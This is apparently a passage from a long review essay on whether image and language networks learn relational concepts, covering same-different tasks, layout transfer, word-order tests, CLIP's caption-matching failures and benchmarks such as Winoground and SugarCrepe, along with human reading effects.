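The results for polygons are easier to explain. A regular triangle has 60-degree corners and a regular pentagon has 108-degree corners. The paper suggests that the networks learned to answer "more" when the dot was near a wide corner and "fewer" when it was near a narrow one, with a few extra rules for squares. In the transfer test, every polygon had corners of at least 120 degrees, so this rule would always give the answer "more". AlexNet did always answer "more" when all its weights had been free to change. But the polygons were at most 42 pixels long, so the networks may also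 have had trouble telling eight sides from ten.

People learned from 150 of the same pictures. They saw each one for half a second and were told whether their answer was right, but not what the categories were. The six students who did the same-different task were about 90% correct after the first 50 pictures. In all three tasks, accuracy on new shapes was not significantly different from accuracy at the end of training. With six students in each of two tasks and 12 in the third, the experiment could have missed a small drop, but probably not one as large as AlexNet's. One student did well on the training polygons but hardly transferred what they had learned to new shapes, as if they had memorised combinations such as a dotted square beside a triangle.

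The comparison is weak evidence of how quickly people learn relations. The students already knew what "same" and "inside" meant and only had to work out which relation the experimenters were using, whereas the networks had to learn the relation itself.

### More shapes and a different way of training

The claim that networks memorise instead of comparing goes back to *Same-different problems strain convolutional neural networks* (2018), which tested fairly small networks. According to Nautilus, Christina Funke and Judy Borowski found in 2020 that increasing the number of layers from six to 50 raised accuracy above 90%. But the same program generated both their training shapes and their test shapes.

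Puebla and Bowers (2021), in *Can Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Learn Same-Different Relations?*, repeated this success with ResNet-50 and then tested it on nine new sets of shapes. They again measured the AUC, this time for telling "same" pictures from "different" ones. The network did well on irregular, regular and open polygons, which looked most like the training shapes. It did poorly on shapes with randomly coloured lines, on arrows and on pairs of vertical lines.

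The network did better when it was trained on every set except the one being tested, and when it was also trained to judge whether the lower object was to the left or right of the upper one. With both changes, the AUC was above 0.9 for every set except the lines and arrows. Puebla and Bowers conclude that the extra training worked by making the training pictures more like the test pictures, because a network that had learned sameness should have improved on all the sets.

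The trouble with lines and arrows could also come from how networks represent the objects, even if they can compare them. "Different" objects differ only in the gap between their two lines in the lines set, and only in which way the arrowheads point in the arrows set. A network that could compare objects but registered mainly which parts each one contained would label many of these pairs "same".

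In *Convolutional Neural Networks Can (Meta-)Learn the Same-Different Relation*, Gupta, Rane and colleagues (2025) changed the training method but not the data. They used networks with only two, four or six convolutional layers, and pictures from the original set and the nine new sets. With ordinary training, the networks mostly did no better than guessing, even on types of shape they had trained on.

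Gupta and colleagues then used meta-learning, which looks for starting weights from which a network can quickly learn any of several tasks. Here each task was to judge sameness for one type of shape. Ordinary training finds a single set of weights φ that minimises the total loss Σ L_t(φ) over the tasks t. Meta-learning instead finds starting weights θ that minimise

Σ L_t(φ_t), where φ_t = θ − α∇L_t(θ)

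The network has weights φ_t after a step of practice on task t, and α sets the size of the step. Starting weights that suit only polygons would do badly after a step of practice on arrows, so the method favours starting weights that capture what the tasks have in common.

The six-layer network scored about 95% on most types of shape left out of its training. It did worse on arrows, lines and scrambled shapes (where one object is a broken-up version of the other). These are the three sets in which "different" objects share most of their parts, which fits the explanation above. Even on lines, the hardest set, it did better than chance. The network practised on four to ten labelled examples before each test, so it probably had some help with the new shapes, unlike Puebla and Bowers's networks. But so few examples could hardly have taught it the relation from scratch.

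This result counts against Puebla's prediction in Nautilus that convolutional networks were "very unlikely" to solve the problem by themselves. Gupta and colleagues needed a different training method but not a new kind of network. Funke had advised caution about such general claims in the Nautilus article.

### Familiar layouts and unfamiliar letters

*Configural processing as an optimized strategy for robust object recognition* (Jang, Sinha and Boix, 2025) provides the strongest evidence that convolutional networks can transfer an arrangement. Its experiments used patterns made of handwritten letters. In the layout task, each class of pattern had the same letters in a different layout. In the letter task, the classes shared a layout but contained different letters.

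Each task had 24 classes. The networks trained on between four and 20 of them and were tested on four new ones. In each test, a network received one example of each new class and a query pattern, which belonged to one of these classes but might be rotated or a different size. The network turned each pattern into a vector and chose the example whose vector was closest to the query's. Guessing would be right 25% of the time.

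With only four training layouts, the networks did not do very well on the layout task. They improved quickly as the number of layouts grew, although the total number of training pictures stayed the same. Jang and colleagues then replaced the letters with A, C, E, F, G, J, L, Q and Y, all new except L. Accuracy dropped considerably on the letter task but was "nearly unchanged" on the layout task.

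Stored templates of the training patterns cannot explain this, because the networks matched new layouts made of new letters. They had learned something about layout that applied to unfamiliar parts, as a relational concept must. But networks trained on the layout task could not do the letter task, so they may have represented little about which letters were present. If so, they represented less than the structural descriptions Biederman proposed for people, which include both the parts and the relations between them.

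Jang and colleagues also trained networks on patterns that differed in both letters and layout, so either cue was enough. When tested on one cue at a time, these networks did much better with layout than with letters. We might expect the opposite if networks always found parts easier to learn. Layout was probably easier because the queries were rotated and resized, which changes every letter's pixels but preserves the letters' relative positions. Handwriting may also have made the letters a less reliable cue. The main findings also held for photographs of faces.

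As in the anagram experiments, early layers responded more to the parts and later layers more to the arrangement. An ImageNet-trained transformer favoured arrangement more strongly than an ImageNet-trained ResNet did.

### Do these studies conflict?

Their results are mostly compatible, because the networks had to do different things. In the layout task, a network only had to encode each pattern, and the experimenters then compared the encodings with a distance formula. In a same-different task, the network has to find two objects in one picture, encode each and compare the encodings itself. Puebla and Bowers mention an earlier experiment that supports this explanation. In it, a network that received the two objects through separate channels learned the same-different task easily.

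The variety of the training examples also matters. Jang and colleagues' networks needed more than four layouts before they transferred well, and Puebla and Bowers's networks did better after training on more types of shape. The networks in the polygon task saw only triangles, squares and pentagons, so a rule about corners was sufficient.

Some relations are also harder for networks than others. *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines* describes two earlier studies in which convolutional networks did well on problems about spatial relations and poorly on those about sameness. *Differential Involvement of EEG Oscillatory Components in Sameness versus Spatial-Relation Visual Reasoning* independently confirmed this difference. Puebla and Bowers's network judged left and right perfectly, but it had trained on that task with every type of shape, so this did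 not test whether it could apply the relation to new types.

The kind of relation can't be the whole explanation, since enclosure is spatial and ResNet-50's score still fell from 99.8% to 59.7% when the outlines became squares. All its training outlines came from one program, so too little variety is a plausible cause of the drop. Nobody seems to have tested this by repeating the enclosure task with many kinds of outline.

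The studies reach conflicting conclusions. Baker, Garrigan and colleagues suspect that larger networks may not overcome the problem without mechanisms dedicated to relations, though they acknowledge that different training might help. The later results support training as the explanation, at least for sameness and simple layouts.

### Transformers and the same-different task

Tartaglini, Feucht and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations*, retrained larger networks that had already learned from photographs, including a vision transformer and a ResNet-50 from CLIP. They used four types of object, and no object appeared in both the training and test pictures. The table gives the median accuracy of five training runs.

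| Network and retraining pictures | Squiggles | Handwritten characters | Coloured shapes | Photographed objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, squiggles | 99.6% | 97.7% | 99.1% | 96.7% |
| Transformer, photographed objects | 50.0% | 68.0% | 99.8% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, squiggles | 97.7% | 82.9% | 86.9% | 82.0% |
| ResNet-50, photographed objects | 50.1% | 59.3% | 93.4% | 97.3% |

The transformer trained on squiggles transferred almost perfectly to objects that look nothing like squiggles. One of its five runs did much worse, so even this training does not always work.

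Two "same" objects in these pictures were identical pixel for pixel, so a network could have succeeded by matching small patches. Tartaglini and colleagues tested this possibility with realistic pictures of three-dimensional objects on a table. Two copies of an object were turned to different angles, and no two objects matched pixel for pixel. Without further training, the CLIP transformers were right 80% to 90% of the time. The other networks did not transfer consistently to the realistic pictures.

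The choice of training pictures made a large difference because the transformer tended to compare colours and textures. After training on coloured shapes, it labelled 89% of pairs "same" when they shared a colour and texture but had different shapes. After training on plain grey versions, it did so for only 2%. When trained on squiggles, which have no colour or texture to compare, the network had to compare shapes. This supports the earlier suggestion that removing the easier cues is the way to teach a network a relation.

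The reason CLIP helped is less clear. Tartaglini and colleagues suggest that it may have been the variety of its training pictures, their number (400 million) or captions containing phrases such as "two of". Transformers can also compare distant patches of an image from the first layer onward, which may have helped. CLIP must have seen many pairs of matching objects before the experiment, so the result doesn't show that a network can learn sameness from squiggles alone. Infants need fewer than ten examples to generalise the relation, though they too have seen a good deal of the world by then.

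### Spatial relations in current models

CLIP's success after retraining does not mean that it uses relations when matching pictures to captions. *Discarded or Unreachable?* (2026) cites several tests in which contrastive image-text models handled spatial relations poorly and did worst on left and right. These tests measure only the final matching score, so they can't show whether the models lack the information about the relation or just don't use it.

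Models that answer questions about pictures have improved a great deal. On BLINK, an older collection of 14 visual tasks, the best model tested scored 51.26% and people scored 95.7%, according to *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026). In *FlowBench* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 94.2% on questions about relations, such as which object is closer or further left. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 89.5% and people scored 87.2%. People and models answered different subsets of the questions, so the comparison is approximate, but the best models are clearly no longer far behind people on such questions.

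Networks do worse on other tests, such as *SpaceCast-Bench* (2026), which tests whether models can predict how a spatial arrangement will change. People scored 87.2%, the best proprietary model 58.0% and the best general-purpose open-weight model 39.3%. Guessing would score 25.9%. Models trained specially for spatial tasks scored between 25.7% and 29.1%, so almost none of that training transferred to this test.

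A model can also score well by relying on which objects usually go together. For example, it can predict that a cup is on a table without using the picture. In *SpatialChain* (2026), Claude 4.6 was correct about 93% of the time on "in front of", but only 76% on "left of" and 83% on "right of", which are harder to predict without the picture.

*GUI-Primitives* (Jahin and Parvez, 2026) controls for such guessing by changing only the relation in an instruction. The screenshot and reference object stay the same, but the correct target changes, for instance from the button left of a search box to the one right of it. None of the 19 models tested chose the correct target more than 32% of the time, but 60% to 92% of their answers landed on neither of the two candidates. Most of the errors therefore don't show that a model confused the relations, and many may come from trouble pointing to an exact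 place on a screen.

These tests mostly use familiar objects in familiar relations, so even a perfect score would not establish that a model has a relational concept, whereas success with new shapes or letters can. It is also hard to be sure that any combination is new to models trained on so much of the internet.

### What remains of the older failures

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people. One question asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. Both require a model to recognise the parts and connect the right ones with each other.

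The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. They averaged 85.8% when they had to be right across repeated tries and close variants of a question. Some of this drop comes from requiring several correct answers, since a model that is right 97% of the time, with unrelated errors, would get four in a row right only 0.97⁴ = 89% of the time. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers across the benchmark, and extra reasoning helped much less with visual perception than with text.

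Some of the errors in perception are miscounts or misjudged colours, not failures to use relations. Kelly and colleagues built the benchmark from questions that at least one of five earlier models had got wrong, so errors are more common than in a random sample of easy questions. *HumanSightBench* (2026) gives further examples of errors that models still make. In one, GPT-6 Astra and three other models judged that a person was looking at the viewer because the head faced forward, although the eyes were turned to the left. The examples don't show how often such errors occur.

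The older experiments are still good evidence about the networks they tested and about how easily a network can learn a rule that works only for its training shapes, but they are poor evidence about what current models can do. The best models now answer most simple questions about relations correctly, and when they fail, they have often answered a nearly identical question correctly. A single such failure shows that a model is unreliable, but doesn't show that it hasn't learned the relation.

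## Do models trained on text use the order of words or only the words?

Language models use word order when an answer depends on it, although many of the tasks researchers have used to test them hardly require it. Contrastive image-text models such as CLIP do much worse. When two captions contain the same words in a different order, these models often do little better than chance at choosing the one that fits a picture.

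Sentences are convenient for testing whether models use arrangement because an experimenter can reorder words without damaging them or creating the seams that appear between shuffled image patches. But a shuffled sentence is also ungrammatical, so a drop in accuracy may only mean that the text was unlike the model's training text.

### Training on shuffled sentences

Sinha, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis*, tested how much worse a language model performs if its main training is done without natural word order. They used RoBERTa, a transformer that learns by filling in hidden words. They trained one copy on ordinary sentences from books and Wikipedia, and another on the same sentences with the words shuffled so that none kept its original place. They trained a third on ordinary sentences but removed its position codes, so it had no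 information about word order at any stage. They then fine-tuned all three on unshuffled examples of several tasks, most of them from GLUE, a standard collection of nine language tasks.

| Task | Natural order | Shuffled | No position codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does this text answer the question? | 92.5% | 89.1% | 77.6% |
| Is this review positive or negative? | 93.8% | 90.4% | 83.2% |
| Does one sentence follow from another? | 86.1% | 82.6% | 63.4% |
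| Do two sentences with very similar wording mean the same? | 94.5% | 89.7% | 57.2% |

Shuffling lowered accuracy by only 3.3 points on average. Sinha and colleagues conclude that RoBERTa succeeds largely because it learns which words occur together.

At least some of the tasks still depend on word order. On the last task in the table, the copy without position codes did about as well as an untrained network (56.6%), while the copy trained on shuffled text reached 89.7%. That copy probably learned to use order during fine-tuning. Accuracy on most of the tasks fell noticeably when Sinha and colleagues shuffled the fine-tuning examples too, which supports this explanation.

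They also tested the models without fine-tuning, by asking them to choose between singular and plural verbs. In "the key to the cabinets is rusty", the verb is singular because "key" is the subject. An unordered list of these words doesn't show whether "key" or "cabinets" is the subject. RoBERTa chose the right verb 91% of the time after training on natural text but only 59% after training on shuffled text, where guessing would give 50%. On a similar test with random words substituted, both versions scored about 68%, but the scores varied widely between training runs.

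*Word Order Does Matter (And Shuffled Language Models Know It)*, a reply by Ravishankar, Abdou and colleagues (2022), reports that models trained on shuffled text retain information about natural word order. Language models split long words into pieces, and shuffling whole words leaves those pieces in order. Even shuffling the pieces leaves some information about order, because the length of a sentence is related to which words it contains. Ravishankar and colleagues also found that many language tasks outside GLUE require knowledge of word order, often more than models can learn from fine-tuning. The small average loss therefore depends as much on which tasks were tested as on what the models learned.

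### Shuffling the test questions

In *Out of Order*, Pham, Bui and colleagues (2020) trained models normally and shuffled only the test sentences. They fine-tuned three similar models, RoBERTa, BERT and ALBERT, on six GLUE tasks with two possible answers. For each model, they kept only the test items it had answered correctly, balanced them so that guessing would score 50%, and shuffled the words of one sentence in each item.

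On five of the six tasks, the models still answered between 76% and 89% of the items correctly. Accuracy fell to 51% on the sixth, judging whether a sentence is grammatical, which is the only task directly about how the words are arranged.

Pham and colleagues argue that a system that truly understood language would reject a shuffled sentence. For example, it would not label "marijuana can cancer How you smoking give lung?" a duplicate of another question about marijuana and cancer. This standard seems too strict, because those words have one plausible meaning, and a person who had to choose between "duplicate" and "not duplicate" might well work it out and choose "duplicate".

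Their other test, swapping two nouns, is more informative because it keeps a sentence mostly grammatical but often changes its meaning. The models left 87% of their correct answers unchanged on a duplicate-question task and 97% on another paraphrase task. Not all of these unchanged answers were mistakes, because some swaps make little difference to the meaning.

### Sentences in which order decides the answer

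Papadimitriou, Futrell and Mahowald (2022) point out in *When classifying grammatical role, BERT doesn't care about word order* that order is usually redundant. Given the words "chef", "onion" and "chopped", a reader can guess that the chef chopped the onion. They cite an experiment in which people successfully guessed which of two nouns was the subject of an English or Russian sentence without seeing the word order. A model can therefore do well on ordinary sentences without using word order.

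To separate the effect of word order from that of the words themselves, Papadimitriou and colleagues trained probes to distinguish subjects from objects, using the vectors that BERT and GPT-2 produced for 1,728 nouns in ordinary sentences. They then tested the probes on pairs of sentences like "The chef chopped the onion" and "The onion chopped the chef". In early layers, the vectors mostly reflected the role a noun usually has. In later layers, the probes could correctly classify the same noun as a subject in one sentence and an object in the other.

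The two sentences contain the same words, so a bag-of-words model could not produce this difference. Knowing roughly which noun comes first was not enough either. When Papadimitriou and colleagues scrambled sentences without moving any word more than two places, new probes did no better than chance on nouns in unusual roles. The progression across layers resembles that of the image networks that did well on visual anagrams, which represented the pieces in early layers and the whole animal in later ones.

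A probe's success shows that the information is present, not that the model uses it. The verb test is better evidence of use because RoBERTa's own predictions depended on which noun was the subject.

### Newer language models

Most current language models learn by predicting the next word, which often depends on the order of the words before it. For example, "is" is more likely than "are" after "the key to the cabinets", but less likely after "the cabinets for the key". A model that only counted words would make avoidable errors throughout its training text.

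*The Geometry of Contextual Relations* (2026) tests language models on pairs of facts. For example, a model reads that Ruby eats the tuna and Simon eats the guava, then has to name Ruby's food. The sentences appear in both orders, in active and passive forms, and with the foods swapped. Every model tested answered all the questions in the paper's calibration set correctly. A bag of words, which discards word order, would not show who eats which food.

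The paper also examines how the models keep the facts apart, by taking the difference between a model's internal state when the question is about one person and its state when the question is about the other. This difference pointed in nearly the same direction for completely different names and foods, with average cosine similarities between 0.88 and 0.93, and it reversed when the two facts swapped places. The models apparently look up "the first fact" or "the second fact", whatever the facts are about. This is close to a relational concept, because the same code for position applies to new contents.

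But the questions test which name goes with which food, not who does what to whom. Since a tuna steak cannot eat Ruby, a model could answer correctly by finding the food mentioned nearest to the name, without representing "eater" and "eaten" as roles.

Restoring word order is harder for language models than using it. *How Order-Sensitive Are LLMs?* (2026) tests whether models can put scrambled fixed expressions back in order. The models often recovered the meaning of an expression but not its exact order. They did best on expressions with parallel halves and worse on those with a verb and an object. This does not show that models fail to use word order when it is intact, since a person might also understand a scrambled proverb without remembering its exact wording.

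Another well-known failure comes from depending too much on order. In the "reversal curse", a model trained on "A is the father of B" learns the statement but fails to answer "Who is the father of B?" If the model had stored the fact as an unordered collection of words, both directions should be equally hard. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) describes two possible causes: the model predicts text from left to right, or it has not learned that "father" and "son" are inverse relations. The question "Who is the son of A?" helps separate them because it requires the inverse relation but keeps A before B, as in the training text.

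Most of the research on shuffled text uses English, which relies heavily on word order to show who did what. *Computation Mechanism Behind LLM Position Generalization* (2025) notes that languages such as Hungarian, Japanese and Latin allow more flexible order. A model trained on Latin could often identify the subject from a noun's ending, so insensitivity to order would be a less serious fault. Studies that compare several languages are still rare, according to *A Typologically Grounded Evaluation Framework for Word Order and Morphology Sensitivity* (2026).

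### Why matching captions gives little reason to learn order

Contrastive image-text models learn from sentences too, but they do not have to predict them. They only have to match each picture with its own caption among the others in the batch. For one picture, CLIP's loss is

loss = −ln [ exp(s₁) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + … + exp(sₙ)) ]

where s₁ is the picture's scaled similarity to its own caption and s₂ to sₙ are its similarities to the other captions.

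Suppose the picture's caption is "the horse is eating the grass", and the other captions describe surfers, pizzas and trains. The words "horse" and "grass" are enough to identify the right caption. If the model already gives it a probability close to 1 from those words alone, learning word order can hardly reduce the loss.

If the batch also contains the caption "the grass is eating the horse", a model that ignores order must give both captions the same similarity to the image. The correct caption can then get a probability of at most one half, so the loss is at least ln 2, or about 0.69. This strongly favors learning order, but a batch of captions drawn at random almost never contains such a pair.

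Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues made this argument in *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words* (2022) and tested it by shuffling all the words in captions. For each of 5,000 pictures, a model had to pick a correct caption from all the captions in the collection. CLIP's first choice was right for 50.3% of pictures with normal captions and 34.1% with shuffled ones. BLIP, another image-text model, scored 81.4% and 69.0%.

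CLIP lost about a third of its accuracy, so Yuksekgonul and colleagues understate its loss when they call such losses marginal. Still, its remaining accuracy of 34.1% is far better than guessing among thousands of captions, so the words alone are enough for much of the task. The researchers also cite a more direct experiment, in which replacing captions with bags of words during contrastive training did not significantly reduce a model's ability to classify pictures.

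### Two pictures and two captions

*Winoground* (Thrush, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) contains 400 sets of two pictures and two captions whose captions contain the same words. In one set, the captions are "some plants surrounding a lightbulb" and "a lightbulb surrounding some plants". A model gets the text score for a set if it rates the right caption higher for each picture, and the image score if it rates the right picture higher for each caption. It gets the group score only if it does both.

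| Observer | Text score | Image score | Group score |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 89.5 | 88.5 | 85.5 |
| VinVL, the best model on the group score | 37.75 | 17.75 | 14.5 |
| CLIP | 30.75 | 10.5 | 8.0 |
| Random scores | 25 | 25 | 16.7 |

A model earns the group score only if it gives both correct pairs higher similarities than both incorrect pairs. There are six ways to choose which two of the four similarities are highest, and only one is right, so a model that assigns similarities at random earns the score one time in six.

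CLIP can do worse than random because its errors are not independent. It may give one picture a higher similarity to both captions, perhaps because that picture is clearer, and it then fails the set even if it distinguishes the captions well. When both pictures came from the same photo series, most of the models had a group score of zero. CLIP is not a strict bag-of-words model, because such a model would give both captions the same similarity to a picture and have a text score of zero.

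Some of the sets also test other abilities. *Semantic Composition in Visually Grounded Language Models* (2023) cites an analysis in which 19.5% of the sets required complex reasoning and 12.5% had unusual wording.

Zhu, Zhang and Tang (2025), in *Test-Time Matching*, argue that the group score underestimates what models can do. They count a set as correct if the two right pairs have a higher total similarity than the two wrong pairs:

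s(picture 1, caption 1) + s(picture 2, caption 2) > s(picture 1, caption 2) + s(picture 2, caption 1)

Suppose picture 1 has a similarity of 0.30 to its own caption, caption 1, and 0.28 to caption 2. Picture 2 has a similarity of 0.23 to its own caption, caption 2, and 0.24 to caption 1. Caption 1 scores higher with both pictures, so the model fails the group score. But the correct pairs total 0.53 and the wrong pairs 0.52, so it passes the new test. The model's similarities reflect the difference between the captions, but the group score misses it because caption 1 scores higher overall.

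Under this rule, a SigLIP model's score rises from 10.25 to 67, while the score for guessing rises from 16.7 to 50. SigLIP therefore goes from below chance to moderately above it. This shows that SigLIP has some information about which caption fits, but not that it can use this information when given one picture at a time.

### Captions that a model can reject without the picture

The ARO benchmark, by Yuksekgonul and colleagues, is much larger. Its part on relations has 23,937 tests in which a model chooses between captions such as "the horse is eating the grass" and "the grass is eating the horse". Its part on descriptions has 28,748 tests in which the captions swap descriptions, as in "the crouched cat and the open door" and "the open cat and the crouched door". Guessing would be right half the time. CLIP scored 59% on relations and 62% on descriptions. BLIP also scored 59% on relations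 but 88% on descriptions.

Yuksekgonul and colleagues then fine-tuned CLIP on batches that included reordered captions and similar pictures. The resulting model, NegCLIP, scored 80% on relations and 71% on descriptions. This looks like good evidence that better training examples can teach a model to use order.

*SugarCrepe* (Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports a serious flaw in this kind of test. Many of the wrong captions are absurd or ungrammatical, so a model can reject them without the picture. Hsieh and colleagues tried two programs that never saw a picture, one that rates how plausible a statement is and one that checks grammar. On nine of ten tasks from existing benchmarks, these programs got the best results, ahead of 17 versions of CLIP.

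The ARO results for individual relations suggest that NegCLIP exploited this flaw. On "wearing" and "riding", where the reversed caption is usually absurd, it scored 99% and 98%, compared with CLIP's 47% and 71%. On "to the left of" and "to the right of", where both captions are equally plausible, NegCLIP scored 50%, no better than guessing. These two relations make up nearly two thirds of the tests, but the overall score weights each relation equally.

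To build SugarCrepe, Hsieh and colleagues had ChatGPT write sensible, fluent wrong captions and checked them by hand. For example, "Man swinging tennis racket while group of people watches" became "Group of people swinging tennis racket while man watches". They then selected items so that plausibility and grammar favoured the wrong caption as often as the right one. The table shows accuracy when the wrong caption swaps two words or phrases in the right one.

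| Observer | Older kind of caption | SugarCrepe |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 71.6% | 63.3% |
| CLIP fine-tuned on ordinary captions | 68.8% | 70.8% |
| CLIP fine-tuned with swapped captions | 94.5% | 76.2% |
| People | 100% | 99.5% |

Training on swapped captions raised scores by 26 points more than ordinary fine-tuning on the older kind of test, but by only 5 points more on SugarCrepe. Most of the apparent improvement therefore came from learning what a wrong caption looks like. The remaining 5 points may be a real improvement in using word order. When the wrong caption swapped two objects, the 17 versions of CLIP scored between 51% and 67%, and people scored 99%.

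### Where CLIP loses the information

CLIP could fail these tests because its vectors don't record which description belongs to which object, or because it compares the vectors in a way that ignores that information. Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025), in *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*, used artificial scenes to separate the two possibilities. For a picture of an orange square and a blue triangle, for example, CLIP had to choose between the correct caption and "a blue square and an orange triangle". Across three sets of pictures, it chose correctly 50% to 56% of the time.

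They then trained separate probes on the image vectors and the caption vectors to name the colour or other attribute of a particular object. The probes were 95% to 99% accurate with images and 99% to 100% with captions, even on combinations absent from training.

A probe that detects which two colours are present can guess between them, so the 12% or so expected from guessing among all eight colours is too low a baseline. Koishigarina and colleagues therefore trained comparison encoders to record which attributes were present but not which object had them. Probes on these encoders still reached 66% for pictures and 85% for captions. The evidence that CLIP connects colours with objects is therefore strong for pictures and somewhat weaker for captions.

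A second experiment used a psychological test called conjunctive search. The task is to detect a single red sphere among many green spheres and red cubes. The picture contains red objects and spheres whether or not the red sphere is there, so only the combination of colour and shape matters. A simple classifier trained on CLIP's image vectors was more than 80% accurate with up to 35 objects, while matching the pictures to captions did no better than chance.

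If both vectors contain the information, it may simply be in different forms. Koishigarina and colleagues tested this by changing the comparison and leaving both encoders as they were. CLIP normally takes the inner product of the image and caption vectors. They multiplied the caption vector by a matrix A first:

similarity = image vector · (A × caption vector)

They trained only the matrix, using captions with exchanged attributes as wrong answers. Accuracy on new artificial scenes rose from 50–58% to 94–97%. A matrix can rearrange the information in a caption vector but cannot add any, so the original vectors must have contained the information needed for the task.

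The matrix helped less with photographs. It raised accuracy on SugarCrepe's exchanges from 62% to 74%, about the same as NegCLIP's 75% but far below people's 99.5%. Poor matching therefore explains CLIP's failures with simple coloured objects well, but probably explains only part of its failures with real scenes. The probes also tested which attribute belongs to which object, not who is doing what to whom.

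### Models that write about pictures

Models that generate text from images do much better than CLIP. Zhu and colleagues report a Winoground group score of 69.75 for GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025. The previous best was 58.75, from GPT-4 with vision using specially designed prompts.

GPT-4.1 scores 69.75 under the stricter matching rule, clearly below the human score of 85.5. Under their more lenient rule it scores 91.38, which they describe as the first result to exceed the human score, but that human score comes from the stricter rule. Any set that passes the stricter rule also passes the lenient one, so people would score at least 85.5 on the lenient rule and probably more. Newer models have probably narrowed the gap, since the best ones now answer most simple questions about relations correctly.

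At least two differences could plausibly explain the improvement over CLIP. A model that writes captions has to predict each word from the words before it, so order affects its loss on every sentence. It can also use the vectors for many parts of the picture as it processes the caption, while CLIP has to compress the picture and the caption into one vector each before comparing them. But GPT-4.1 is far more capable than CLIP in other ways, so the comparison doesn't show which difference matters.

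### How carefully do people read?

People also sometimes overlook changes in word order. *Transposed-word effects when reading serially* describes a 2018 experiment by Jonathan Mirault, Joshua Snell and Jonathan Grainger, who asked people to judge quickly whether five words formed a grammatical sentence. Participants found it harder to reject "The white was cat big", which becomes grammatical if "was" and "cat" are swapped, than "The white was cat slowly", which no swap can make grammatical.

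Readers may not notice such a transposition. Snell and Melo (2024) demonstrate this in *Do Love You Me?* by hiding one in the first sentence of their abstract.

Psychologists disagree about what causes the transposed-word effect. One explanation is that people recognise several words at once and are uncertain about their positions. On this basis, *Word position coding in reading is noisy* predicts more errors when the exchanged words are next to each other, as in "the can man run", and later work describes the results as confirming that prediction. The other explanation is that people read each word in turn and then infer the most sensible sentence. *The transposed-word effect provides no unequivocal evidence for parallel processing* found the effect even when words appeared one at a time, which favours inference. But according to *Letters, Words, Sentences, and Reading*, the effect is consistently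 stronger when all the words appear together, so both explanations may be partly right.

Plausibility can also override grammar. In 2003 the psychologist Fernanda Ferreira reported that people listening to passive sentences often misidentified who did what, especially when the event was implausible, such as a man biting a dog.

These findings make the results of shuffling tests less damning. Like the models that Pham and colleagues tested, people often settle on the most plausible meaning of a jumbled sentence. But people still use word order. They found the transposed sentences harder to reject but could still reject them, and they can understand "The onion chopped the chef" even though it is absurd. They also choose the right caption almost every time on SugarCrepe. CLIP's errors there are unlike the errors people make with jumbled sentences, because both captions are plausible and there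 is no time pressure.

### Why can CLIP-type models recognise anagrams but not captions?

CLIP-type image encoders such as SigLIP were among the best at recognising both animals in a visual anagram, which seems to conflict with their failures on captions.

Anagrams and Winoground require different things of a model. An anagram tests the layout within one object. The possible answers are different words, such as "wolf" and "elephant", so the text encoder only has to tell nine animal names apart, and word order makes no difference. Winoground mostly tests relations between objects, and its captions differ only in word order. To succeed, a model has to represent the relation in both the picture and the caption, then match the two.

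Contrastive training also gives a model more reason to learn the layout of an animal's parts than the order of words in a caption. A batch can easily contain one caption about a wolf and another about an elephant, so confusing the two animals increases the loss. If their parts look alike, the image encoder has a reason to use their layout. Captions that differ only in word order rarely appear in the same batch, so confusing them adds almost nothing to the loss.

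A model can therefore score high on anagrams while ignoring who does what to whom. It's also possible that the image encoder represents these relations and CLIP loses them when it compares the image with the text, as it does with colours. A test would be to train a probe to distinguish a dog chasing a cat from a cat chasing a dog, using only the image vector. The test pictures would need to show pairs of animals that weren't in the training pictures, because otherwise the probe could succeed by memorising what each chase looks like.

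## What would show that a learned concept includes relations?

The strongest evidence combines the two kinds of test described so far. The system's response should change when the same parts are rearranged, and stay much the same when new parts stand in the same relation. Tests inside the network can add to this evidence. If the network represents the relation and uses it, altering that representation should change the response predictably.

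### Crossing parts with arrangement

An experimenter can run both tests at once by combining different parts with different arrangements. Suppose a network has learned to label pictures of buckets, which have a handle above a container. If the experimenter attaches the same handle to the side, only the arrangement is wrong. A lampshade above a lamp base has the right arrangement but the wrong parts. The design also needs parts the network has not seen in a bucket, such as a handle made of chain and a star-shaped tub.

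The table gives invented figures for how often networks with three different concepts would answer "bucket".

| Parts | Arrangement | Parts-only | Fixed-arrangement | Relational |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar handle and container | handle above | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Familiar handle and container | handle at the side | 90% | 10% | 10% |
| Lampshade and lamp base | shade above | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Lampshade and lamp base | shade at the side | 5% | 5% | 5% |
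| New handle and container | handle above | 5% | 5% | 80% |
| New handle and container | handle at the side | 5% | 5% | 10% |

For each set of parts, we can calculate

arrangement effect = score in the right arrangement − score in the wrong arrangement

With the familiar parts, the effect is 0 points for the parts-only concept and 80 points for both the template and the relational concept. Only the new parts distinguish those two, with an effect of 0 points for the template and 70 for the relational concept. The lamp tests whether a concept is too broad, because a network that had learned only "one thing above another" would call the lamp a bucket.

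As with the face made of buttons, a template could still pass the test if its detectors responded to a wide enough range of inputs. This is less of a problem for relations such as "above" and "same", which can hold between any two things, because the experimenter can choose new parts that look nothing like the old ones.

The design works for any response an experimenter can measure, including the activity of a feature inside a network. It also works for a reward model, a network that scores answers to train another model. Suppose a reference text gives the dose of one drug as 200 mg and another as 400 mg. An answer that swaps the doses contains the same words as the correct one, so a reward model that ignored arrangement would score them equally. The test with new parts could use invented drug names.

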